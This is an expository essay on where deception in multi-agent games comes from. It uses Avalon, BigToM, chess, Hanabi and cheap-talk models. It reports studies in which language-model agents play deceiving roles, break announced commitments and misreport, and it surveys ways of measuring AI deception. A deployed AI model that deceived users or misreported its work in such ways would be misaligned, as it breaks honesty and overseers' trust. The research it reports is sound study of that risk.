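# Sources of deception in multi-agent games: imperfect information, conflicting interests and false initial beliefs

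## The three sources and what counts as deception

Deception in games means misleading another player, by words or moves, about something that affects that player's choices. A poker player deceives by betting heavily on a weak hand, and a negotiator by inventing a rival offer. Philosophers have long argued over what separates deceiving from lying, and economists have modeled when anyone can mislead a rational listener. More recently, computer scientists have used hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, to test language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. The experimenter knows every secret role, so can compare what a player said with what was true.

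Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling*, traced deception and misinformation to three sources. Imperfect information, where some player has to choose without knowing everything that has happened, is the "primary source". Conflicting interests, where players rank the possible outcomes differently, are the "primary driver". A false initial belief, which a player holds before the exchange begins, leads to "self-misinformation". They take their examples of the first two from Avalon, a board game of secret loyalties, and illustrate the third with BigToM, a set of test questions about what other people believe. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, a preprint of the same work, ran all their experiments in Avalon, and the published version added BigToM.

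The claim gets two sentences per source in one appendix and leaves a good deal open. Two of the sources are each described as "primary". Avalon has both hidden roles and opposed teams, so the two Avalon examples cannot show which condition produced the deceit. In the BigToM example, a man named Noor thinks a pitcher holds oat milk after a coworker has swapped in almond milk, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to fool him. Whether his false belief is a source of deception depends on how deception is defined.

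### Avalon, BigToM and the agents that play

Wang and colleagues use the six-player version of Don Eskridge's game Avalon. Each player draws a secret role, and some roles give the player secret knowledge.

| Role | Side | What the player knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Good | Which two players are evil |
| Percival | Good | Which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which |
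| Loyal Servant of Arthur (two players) | Good | Only their own role |
| Morgana | Evil | Who the Assassin is |
| Assassin | Evil | Who Morgana is |

A game has at most five quests. Before each one, the current leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and all six vote. The team needs a majority, so a tie rejects it. After a rejection, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. In one game the paper logs, the five quests called for teams of two, three, four, three and four.

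The members of an approved team each decide in secret whether to support the quest or sabotage it. Good players must support it, evil players may do either, and a single sabotage card makes the quest fail. Everyone sees the cards at once, without names, so a failed two-player quest proves that at least one of the pair is evil but not which one. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, good wins unless the Assassin, who gets one guess, correctly identifies Merlin.

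This last rule gives the good side something to hide as well. Merlin can steer the others away from the evil players, but doing so too openly makes it easy for the Assassin to identify Merlin. For *AVCORP*, a collection of 5,000 annotated Avalon utterances, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the special roles and kept three good players and two evil ones, so only the evil side had something to hide.

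BigToM (Gandhi et al., 2023; spelled "BigTom" in Wang et al.) consists of 5,000 items, each a short story with a question about what its character believes or will do. Every item has a definite right answer, unlike a remark in a round of Avalon.

The players in these experiments are language-model agents. The experimenters write a prompt that gives the model a player number, a role, the private knowledge that goes with the role, the state of the game and the dialogue so far. The model replies with a passage of thinking, which the other players never see, and a public statement, which the game program adds to a shared transcript. The next agent's prompt includes that transcript. ReCon, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds more private guessing and revising before the agent speaks. The prompt for an agent playing Morgana also includes an instruction to pretend to be Merlin and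 mislead the good side, so the idea of deceiving need not come from the model.

### Lying, withholding and honest error

The most useful definition of deception for games is intentionally leading another player to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes a similar definition from the philosopher T. L. Carson, which also requires the belief to be false. The two definitions give different results in a story by Sartre. A prisoner, hoping to mislead his guards, tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Under Carson's definition, the prisoner has not deceived anyone about the hiding place. Evil players in Avalon can hardly tell the truth by accident in this way when they talk about their own loyalty, since they know it for certain.

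Saad and colleagues use the same intentional definition but add that the deceiver must be advancing a goal of its own. This excludes cases where someone misleads another person purely for that person's good, which are common at hospital bedsides but rare in Avalon.

A lie, on the traditional definition, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to another person intending that person to believe it. Morgana lies when she tells the table that she is a Loyal Servant. She also lies to Merlin, but she does not deceive him, because a lie deceives only if the listener believes it and Merlin already knows what she is.

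A player can also deceive without lying. Suppose the Assassin secretly sabotages a quest and then remarks that Player 3 was on the team. The remark is true and Player 3 is innocent. If a Servant suspects Player 3 as a result, the Assassin has deceived that Servant with a true statement, which philosophers call paltering.

Merlin withholds information when he keeps the names of the evil players to himself. This leaves the Servants ignorant but not mistaken, like someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia, as opposed to someone who thinks it is Riga. Withholding becomes deception when its purpose is to maintain a false belief. If Percival already believes Morgana is Merlin, and Morgana dodges a question that would give her away, she deceives him without saying anything false. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan used a much broader definition in 1977, under which simply letting someone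 continue to lack a true belief can be deception.

A Servant who sincerely accuses the wrong player misleads the other players by mistake. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its purpose, so the term covers both this accusation and Morgana's lie. It fits Noor's case less well, because he formed his false belief about the milk by missing an event and received no false message.

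### Sobel's definition for games

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs, so one can check for it with arithmetic. In the basic model, a Sender learns the true state of the world, θ, and sends a message, m. A Receiver hears m, assigns a probability to each possible state, written µ(· | m), and makes a decision.

Lying depends only on the accepted meaning of words. If m means "the state is one of these" and θ is not among them, m is a lie. If θ is among them, m is true, and if m names θ alone, it is the whole truth. Deception depends on what else the Sender could have said. The message m is deceptive if there is some other message n, one that leaves the true state with a probability above zero, such that

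µ(· | m) = p µ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

for some p from 0 up to but not including 1, and some set of beliefs ρ that gives the true state no chance at all. In words, the beliefs after m are the beliefs after n, watered down with pure error.

Percival is the simplest case. He knows that Players 1 and 2 are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. Player 2 is Merlin. Suppose Percival would assign the truth a probability of 50 percent after a bland remark from Morgana, but only 30 percent after she confidently impersonates Merlin. The impersonation is deceptive, with p equal to 0.6 and ρ placing all its probability on the wrong answer.

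The test is less obvious when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a Servant suspects A, B and C of being the Assassin, and A, who is the Assassin, can make only two remarks. The first would leave the Servant's suspicions of A, B and C at 50, 30 and 20 percent. The second blames B and would leave them at 25, 65 and 10 percent. Blaming B is deceptive because, compared with the first remark, it halves suspicion of both A and C and moves the difference to B, who is innocent. Now suppose the second remark would instead leave the suspicions at 40, 55 and 5 percent. The Servant would still suspect A less than after the first remark, but blaming B would not be deceptive in Sobel's sense, because it would cut suspicion of C, who is also innocent, by a larger proportion than suspicion of A. The Servant's beliefs would be less accurate about A and B but more accurate about C.

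Sobel also defines a stricter grade, in which a message is strongly deceptive if some alternative message would have moved the Receiver's beliefs straight toward certainty in the truth, reducing the probability of every false state by the same proportion. The two grades are equivalent when there are only two possible states, but strong deception is unusual when there are three or more, and blaming B does not qualify.

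Deception is measured against the most accurate beliefs the Sender could have given the Receiver, not against what the Receiver believed beforehand. A half-truth that leaves the Receiver better informed is still deceptive if the Sender could have told the full truth and been believed. By this test, Merlin's silence can count as deceiving the Servants if they would have believed him, even though he doesn't want them to believe anything false. Some lies, however, are not deceptive. If every letter of recommendation exaggerates and every reader discounts for it, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. Nor can a Sender's messages deceive a Receiver who ignores them all.

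This definition doesn't depend on anyone's gains or losses, for which Sobel has separate terms. A message is damaging if another one would have led the Receiver to a better decision. A bluff is a deceptive message or move that the Sender would not have chosen if the Receiver had known the truth. An evil player who supports a quest to protect her cover comes close to bluffing in this sense, because she would have no cover to protect if the other players knew her role.

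### Looser measures in studies of language models

Intention is hard to establish in a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's apparent beliefs shift easily with context, and that models readily take the description of a situation as a cue to play a part. Many studies therefore measure something observable instead.

Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, counts as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it because it lacks accurate information, because training rewarded it for agreeing with users, or because it is pursuing an objective that the user's belief would serve. All three cases count as deception under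 this definition. Shi calls only the third strategic deception, and only when there is evidence that the model chose the output because it would mislead. In experiments with games, Shi measures the gap between the move an agent announces and the move it makes.

Other studies define deception differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also does not require intention, but it does require that the false belief lead the receiver to act in a way that helps the system. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the hidden-role video game Among Us, treats deception as an action that shifts other agents' beliefs and votes, and measures it by its effect on outcomes. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents that carry out tasks for a user, compares what the agent reported with the record of what it did. It does not count honest uncertainty or openly incomplete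 work as deception. It counts an omission as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact and the fact was important enough that leaving it out gave the user a false picture.

Belief can be defined by how an agent acts, without guessing at minds. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates such a definition from Ward and colleagues. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently had it observed the claim to be false. By that standard, a Servant who puts Morgana on a team, but would have left her off on learning her role, believes she is good.

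The definitions agree on the central case and part company quickly after it.

| Case | Intentional definition | Sobel's definition | Looser measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgana says she is Merlin and Percival believes her | Deception | Deception, if a blander remark would have left him nearer the truth | Deception |
| The Assassin truthfully notes that an innocent player was on a failed quest, and a Servant suspects that player | Deception | Deception, if another remark would have left the Servant nearer the truth | Deception by its effect on beliefs; invisible to a comparison of announcements with moves |
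| Merlin stays silent and the Servants remain unsure | Withholding | Deception, if they would have believed him | Silence alone is not enough for *AgentDecept* |
| A Servant sincerely accuses an innocent player | Honest error | No deception, judged by what the Servant believes | Deception for Shi, if the pattern is systematic |
| An agent announces one move, nobody believes it, and it makes another | A failed attempt at most | No deception | A broken promise, which Shi's measure counts |

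The intentional definition is the best fit for a question about the sources of deception. Conflicting interests can only motivate things a player does for a reason, so a measure that counts unnoticed errors along with planned deceit will obscure their effect. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly argues that broad behavioral definitions help classify risks but are too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone. Rates of "deception" from studies with looser measures may include promises that an agent broke without having planned to.

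The stricter definition is harder to apply because it requires evidence of purpose. In Avalon, the agents' private text provides some. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent playing Morgana privately decides to leave her ally, the Assassin, off a team to win the good players' trust. In public she cites the Assassin's presence on a failed mission, which is true but not her real reason. This is good evidence that the agent chose its words to mislead, but weaker evidence about the model, which was following instructions to play a deceiver.

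We can ask three questions about each of the sources, which are imperfect information, conflicting interests and false initial beliefs. Does it create an opportunity to deceive, a motive to deceive, or a vulnerability in the target? Is it necessary for deception? Is it sufficient for deception, even without the other two?

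## Imperfect information: what players cannot see

Nobody can mislead a player about something the player already knows for certain, so deception requires some ignorance. Wang and colleagues attribute that ignorance to imperfect information. Game theorists use this term more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and deception does not require imperfect information in the narrower sense.

### Unseen moves and unknown types

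A basic description of a game, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. A game has incomplete information if some player doesn't know part of that description, and imperfect information if some player doesn't know what has already happened in play. *Bayesian Games*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes, makes the same distinction between uncertainty about payoffs and uncertainty about previous actions. A firm that can't tell whether its rival has high or low costs has incomplete information, because the costs determine what the rival stands to gain. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors have complete information, since both know the rules and what each result is worth, but they have imperfect information because neither sees the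 other's choice before choosing.

Incomplete information is hard to analyze because the firm has beliefs about its rival's costs, the rival has beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi proposed adding a move at the start of the game. In this move, chance draws each player's "type", meaning everything private about that player, from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then learns only part of the result. The enlarged game has complete information because all the players know its rules, but that information is imperfect because they haven't seen the full result of the draw. An equilibrium of the enlarged game, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, gives an equilibrium of the original.

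In Avalon, someone makes this draw by dealing role cards from a deck. A role determines what a player wants, whether the player may sabotage a quest, and what the player knows about the others, so it is a type in Harsanyi's sense. Because everyone knows which six cards are in the deck but the deal is secret, Avalon is a game of complete but imperfect information.

Harsanyi's basic version requires the players' beliefs to fit a single set of odds. A newcomer who thinks the deck contains only one evil card violates that requirement. Harsanyi extended the theory to such cases, but the newcomer's problem is a false initial belief, which would remain whatever cards were dealt.

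### What each Avalon role cannot tell apart

An information set is a group of points in a game that the player about to move cannot tell apart, so the player must follow the same plan at all of them. In a game of perfect information, every information set contains a single point.

Six-player Avalon has 360 possible deals, because six cards can go to six seats in 720 ways and swapping the two Loyal Servants changes nothing. A Servant knows only his own card, so the other five roles could be in any of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders around the table. The same count for the other roles requires only the list of who sees whom. *InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 30 games between human players, gives that list for the same six-player version.

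| Role | Assignments the player cannot tell apart | Possible evil pairs | What the player is unsure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal Servant | 120 | 10 | Every other player's role |
| Percival | 6 | 6 | Which of two players is Morgana, and which of the other three is the Assassin |
| Merlin | 6 | 1 | Which evil player is Morgana, and which of three good players is Percival |
| Morgana or the Assassin | 12 | 1 | Which of four good players is Merlin, and which is Percival |

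Percival's and Merlin's information sets each contain six assignments, but Merlin knows who is evil and Percival doesn't. All six of Merlin's assignments have the same evil pair, and what he doesn't know hardly matters to him. (If the organizer also tells him which of the two is Morgana, his six become three.) Each of Percival's six has a different evil pair, so he is still far from knowing whom to keep off a team. An evil player can therefore pass as good to Percival or a Servant, but never to Merlin.

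To a Servant, each of the other five players has a 0.4 probability of being evil. If he includes himself and picks the rest of his team at random, the team has no evil players 60 percent of the time with two members in total, 30 percent with three and 10 percent with four. The five probabilities depend on one another because exactly two players are evil. Suppose Morgana convinces the Servant that an innocent player is certainly evil. He then believes that only one of the other four is evil, so the probability he assigns to Morgana and to the Assassin falls from 0.4 to 0.25 each. One successful false accusation therefore protects both evil players, even if neither has said anything about their own loyalty. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes an Avalon-playing program that estimates the five hidden loyalties given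 that exactly two are evil, and revises the estimates as quests succeed or fail.

The evil players also lack information. They know who is good but not which good player is Merlin, and a blind guess finds him one time in four. In the human games that Li and colleagues recorded, the evil side identified Merlin in 41 percent of the 22 games that reached a guess. This suggests that Merlins reveal hints of their role, but the sample is small, and blind guessing would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time. Also, seven of the guesses were made early, perhaps when the evil players felt sure.

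### Deception on an open board

Players can deceive one another without secret roles. In Shi's experiments, language-model agents played games in which every agent knew every payoff. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced an order to the others, and then made its real choice. When all five agents ran on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, their choices differed from their announcements 98.4 percent of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the announcement had already differed from the private plan. It is less clear whether they fooled anyone, since each agent could see from earlier rounds how unreliable such announcements were.

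The board game Diplomacy has the same structure on a larger scale. Seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe that everyone can see. They negotiate, write their orders in secret, and reveal them simultaneously. France can promise England to stay out of the English Channel and then write an order to sail into it. England knows what France wants and where every French fleet is, but not what orders France has written.

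Both games still have imperfect information, because players choose without seeing one another's choices. But a promise can mislead even if the players take turns in full view. Suppose one player says, "Pull your army back now and I'll pull mine back next turn." The other player does so, and the first player then attacks. The second player could see every past move but was misled about one that hadn't happened yet. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games for testing language models, includes two games, Survivor and Dead Last, that it describes as having no hidden information. Players win or lose these by forming alliances and persuading others, so they still have plenty to mislead one another about.

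Chess players can deceive each other without even making a promise. Chemeketa Community College's *Information*, a course text on game design, gives chess as a standard example of perfect information, yet players set traps. In an old one called Légal's Mate, White moves a knight that was shielding the queen from a bishop. If Black takes the queen, White gives checkmate two moves later. Black can see every piece and could in principle work out the whole sequence. Only White's plan is hidden, and a player who could calculate perfectly wouldn't need to know it. By contrast, a Servant in Avalon with unlimited time to think would still face 120 possible role assignments.

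Whether the chess player is deceiving anyone depends on intention. White may hope that Black will mistake the exposed queen for a blunder. If so, White is trying to make Black believe something false. But White might also play the knight move with no intention to deceive, because the move is sound. If Black captures the knight instead of the queen, White takes the bishop and comes out a pawn ahead.

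Deception therefore does not require imperfect information in the technical sense, but the target must be ignorant of something that bears on their choice, such as a role, a written order, a future move or the consequences of a visible position. This is nearly true by definition, since nobody holds a false belief about something they know.

One could rescue the stronger claim by treating trustworthiness as a type, in Harsanyi's sense, and saying that chance decided before the game whether this player would keep promises. The broken promise then becomes a case of imperfect information. This is a good way to build a model, but it means that every game between people who can't read each other's minds has imperfect information. Calling imperfect information the primary source of deception would then do little to explain why Avalon contains so much more deceit than most games.

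### Hidden cards without a motive

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees every hand except their own. They work toward a shared score by trying to lay down cards of each color in numerical order. A player can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards share a color or a number, and the rules require hints to be true.

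Although Hanabi players know less about their own cards than poker players do, nobody gains from leaving a partner with a less accurate idea of their hand. Partners do misread hints, but these are honest mistakes. Experienced groups also use a convention they call a bluff, in which a hint gets a partner to play a card that may not be the one the partner expects. The whole team still wants that card played. Hidden information gives Hanabi players an opportunity to deceive each other but no reason to do so, so it is not sufficient on its own for the kind of deceit found in Avalon.

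### When players can prove what they say

Adding a motive doesn't guarantee deception either. Most talk in Avalon is what economists call cheap talk. It has no direct effect on payoffs, binds no one, and cannot be checked. Role cards stay face down, so anyone can claim any role. The players whom Li and colleagues recorded have stock terms for openly claiming to be Percival and for making a rival claim.

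Hiding information is harder when players can prove their claims. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that the sender (the player with the information) reveals all the evidence in equilibrium "if the sender can prove any true claim", as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes the result. Economists call this unraveling. Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and has a certificate that proves it. The seller can show the certificate or say nothing, and the buyer then pays a price equal to the quality they expect.

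1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would do better to show their certificates.
2. Once they do, a silent seller must have quality 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer pays 2. The seller with quality 3 now gains by showing the certificate.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, and the buyer pays 1.50. The seller with quality 2 shows the certificate.
4. Only the seller with quality 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. The buyer recognizes the silence for what it is and pays 1.

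The same reasoning works for any range of qualities. In any group of silent sellers whose products differ in quality, the one with the best product gains by revealing its quality, because it is worth more than the group's average. The seller starts with a secret and would like the buyer to overestimate the product, but the buyer ends up with no false belief about it.

The argument assumes that the seller certainly has the evidence and that the buyer knows this. It also assumes that the seller can show the evidence for free and cannot forge it. Every seller must want to seem better than they are, so that silence can only be a bad sign. Finally, the buyer must work out what silence implies.

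Sellers can hide low quality again if some of them have no certificate. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their quality, have none. A silent seller might then have a bad product or might only lack a certificate. In equilibrium, sellers with certificates for quality 3, 4 or 5 show them, and those with certificates for 1 or 2 keep quiet. The average quality among silent sellers is 18/7, or about 2.57, so a silent seller with quality 1 receives more than twice what the product is worth.

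Real buyers are also less skeptical than the unraveling argument assumes. In a simple disclosure game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), the informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart of the total lifetime cost of one particular model. A buyer who followed the unraveling argument would wonder which other charts the salesman had chosen not to show.

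Avalon's rules don't let players prove anything about their cards. If each player also had a card showing only "good" or "evil" and could reveal it, the four good players would do so at once, and the two who refused would be the evil pair. The good side could then complete its quests without any hints from Merlin. The Assassin would have to guess at random which of the four was Merlin, so good would win three games in four.

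Now suppose the players could show only their full role cards. In the game that Wang and colleagues logged, the first, second and fourth quests needed two, three and three members. If Percival and both Servants showed their cards, these three proven good players could fill those teams and give good its three successes. But the only players who hadn't shown a card would be Merlin, Morgana and the Assassin, so the Assassin could identify Merlin and win the game for evil. The Servants therefore have to keep their own harmless roles secret to protect Merlin's, which breaks the assumption that only players with something bad to hide stay silent.

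### What is hidden from a language model

A language-model agent's context is the text the model receives before it replies. Two agents in a game may run on the same model, in which case they know different things about the deal only because their contexts contain different text. For example, Merlin's prompt lists the evil players, while a Servant's prompt does not. The game program by He and colleagues controls who sees what by marking every message as public, visible to one team, or private to one agent.

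A model may not draw the right conclusion from the text in its context. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent playing Percival knows that Players 1 and 2 are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. Player 1 then proposes a team of the two of them. Merlin knows who is evil and would be unlikely to choose Morgana, so a good human player would conclude that Player 1 is Morgana, which cuts the possible role assignments from six to three. The agent replied that it did not know which player was which.

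An agent with a secret has to use the private text to decide what to say without revealing the secret. The party game Chameleon tests this. Every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word, and each player gives a clue to show that they know it. If the group identifies the chameleon, the chameleon can still win by guessing the word, much as the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), language-model agents often identified the chameleon, but their clues gave away so much that the chameleon then guessed the word more than 82 percent of the time on average. Excluding one pairing of models, the players who knew the word won less than 6 percent of games.

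He and colleagues found similar leaks with ten models, all smaller or older than the best available in 2026. Half of the models gave away their side's secret in Chameleon and in Spyfall, a game with a secret location. The stronger ones kept the word out of their Chameleon clues but often named it in the discussion afterwards. Models that kept secrets well also tended to do well on a test of tracking what each person in a conversation knows, with correlations of 0.85 for Chameleon and 0.91 for Spyfall. The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were only 0.34 to 0.51. These figures are rough because they come from just ten models, but they fit the idea that an agent leaks when it loses track of what the others can see.

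Shi used the Diner's Dilemma to test a version of the idea that an agent that knows more is harder to exploit. In this game, a diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but each of the five diners scores 2 points if they all order it and 3 if they all order the cheap one. Shi placed one agent among four that ran on a different model. The agents announced their orders one after another, so the first had heard no announcements before making its own and the last had heard four. Shi ran 20 trials of ten rounds for each arrangement.

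| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's average score, speaking first | Lone agent's average score, speaking last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.15 | 6.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | 5.99 | 5.54 |

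Speaking last did not protect the lone Llama agent. When it played with four GPT-5.2 agents, it fell further behind them if it spoke last than if it spoke first, and their average was 2.68 rather than 2.37. Shi's explanation is that Llama used announcements to coordinate, ordering the cheap meal when the others said they would, whereas the GPT and Claude agents treated them as cheap talk. If so, hearing more announcements would only give Llama more reason to cooperate with agents that were not going to cooperate.

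That account of Llama's losses is plausible, but the test of information is weaker than it seems. Every agent heard all the announcements before making its final choice, so the last speaker had extra information only when deciding what to announce. That information was public and consisted of promises, which could be false. Merlin, by contrast, learns who the evil players are when the roles are dealt, so that knowledge doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

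## Conflicting interests: why a player would mislead

Hanabi players have plenty of chances to mislead their partners but no reason to do so. In Avalon, what one side gains the other loses, so it is natural to think that conflicting interests supply the motive for deception. The argument has three premises:

1. A player misleads someone in order to change what that person does.
2. If two players rank the outcomes in the same way, the choice that the listener would make on learning the truth is also the one the speaker prefers. A false belief cannot improve on it.
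3. If they rank the outcomes differently, a false belief can lead the listener to a choice that suits the speaker better.

A conflict of interests may not always give a player a reason to deceive, and players may also deceive people whose interests don't conflict with their own.

In a game, players' beliefs affect the result only through their actions, so the premise that players mislead others to change their behavior is close to true. Outside games, people also mislead others to spare their feelings or to look good. Many people dislike lying itself, so a player who would gain from a lie may still tell the truth. Eilat and Neeman (2023) point to an extensive experimental literature on this aversion.

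Shared interests remove the motive to mislead only if the listener will act sensibly on the truth and nobody else is listening. A player might tell a nervous teammate that a decisive quest hardly matters, to keep them calm. Merlin has a stronger reason to mislead his own side, because the Assassin hears everything he tells them.

A conflict can also be too small to give the speaker a motive to mislead. Suppose the right amount for a client to invest is $0, $25, $50 or $75. An adviser knows which, and wants the client to invest $10 more. If the client believes whatever he says, the adviser tells the truth, because that leaves the investment $10 below his ideal, while naming the next amount up would put it $15 above. An adviser who wanted $20 more would exaggerate, because he would end up $5 over instead of $20 short. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) gives a similar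 example and points out that the adviser is no longer honest once the possible amounts are close enough together for him to exaggerate slightly.

The argument also leaves out the listener, who may know about the conflict and allow for it.

### How a known conflict makes talk vague

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the listener knows exactly how the speaker is biased. In the simplest version of their model, a sender learns the state, ω, which is a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The sender then sends a message, which is cheap talk, and the receiver chooses an action, a, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be higher than the state by a fixed bias, b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their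 own ideal:

receiver's loss = (a − ω)²

sender's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The sender cannot simply report the state. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add b to the true state. If the receiver subtracted b to compensate, the sender would add 2b, and so on.

The sender can credibly give a less precise report by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and revealing only which interval contains the state. The receiver then does best to choose the midpoint of that interval.

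Such reports are credible only if the sender never gains by naming the wrong interval. The critical case is a state exactly on the boundary between two neighboring intervals, where the sender must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other. Let the lower interval have length L and the upper one length U. The lower midpoint is L/2 below the boundary and the upper midpoint is U/2 above it, so the point halfway between these two actions is (U − L)/4 above the boundary. The sender's ideal action is b above the boundary. The sender is indifferent only if those two points coincide, which requires

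(U − L)/4 = b, or U = L + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length ℓ, their lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Because ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

When b = 0.12, the expression 2bN(N − 1) equals 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one has length 0.74. The sender says "low" if the state is below 0.26 and "high" if it is above, and the receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63. At exactly 0.26, the sender's ideal action is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses. A sender who sees 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and one who sees 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so both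 report truthfully.

A cut at 0.5 would fail. The receiver would respond with 0.25 or 0.75. A sender who saw 0.45 would want 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, and would falsely say "high".

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the finest possible division for several biases. The last row below follows from the same inequality.

| Bias, b | Most intervals possible | Cuts between intervals | Receiver's average squared error |
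|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.0833 |

Coarser divisions are also equilibria, including one called babbling, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist and gave a correct proof.

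A known conflict therefore makes the sender's messages vague, but it does not let the sender fool the receiver. When b is 0.12, a receiver who hears "high" correctly concludes that the state is above 0.26. The receiver's action is usually somewhat off, but it is too high as often as too low. Neither message is deceptive under Sobel's definition, because the only other message would rule out the true state. The literal wording makes no difference. If the sender announced "0.9" for every state above 0.26, almost every announcement would be a lie, but the receiver would understand it to mean "above 0.26".

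The vagueness hurts the sender too. With two intervals and a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.0496. If the sender could commit to reporting the exact state, the receiver would believe the reports and the sender would lose only 0.0144. Without that commitment, the receiver can't trust exact reports because the sender is tempted to exaggerate.

These results assume that the receiver interprets messages correctly, and real receivers often don't. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, summarize experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted information too heavily. A receiver who makes the first mistake can be deceived even when the conflict is openly known. Human senders also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, as do the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues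 tested. An aversion to lying might explain some of this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such an aversion to the model and finds that senders with low states reveal them exactly, while those with high states make the same claims as one another.

### Wholly opposed interests

Wolitzky notes that if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and both know it, every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. The listener can ignore the speaker, and the speaker can say the same thing whatever the truth is, so talk cannot leave either of them worse off than babbling would. This means neither can gain from talk, because any gain would be the other's loss.

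For example, if everyone in a game of Avalon knows who Morgana is and she recommends Player 3 for the next quest, the good players do best to ignore her. If they took her advice, she would recommend the Assassin, and if they did the opposite, she would recommend a good player to keep that player off the team.

Players whose interests conflict on one question can still communicate honestly about another. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale whatever the products are worth, so the customer learns nothing from general praise. But the seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, so the customer can believe the comparison. With the example's numbers, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and both sides are better off.

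### Known conflict, hidden sides

Everyone in Avalon knows that two players want the quests to fail, but Percival and the Servants don't know which two. A Servant who ignored everyone would also ignore his three allies, including Merlin. So he has to listen to players who might be enemies, which gives the evil players a chance to mislead him that they wouldn't have if their roles were public.

An enemy can gain by being helpful for a while. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, one agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second agent becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and an enemy may do this to exploit the trust later. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in such models as a period of trust-building followed by exploitation, after which the trust is gone.

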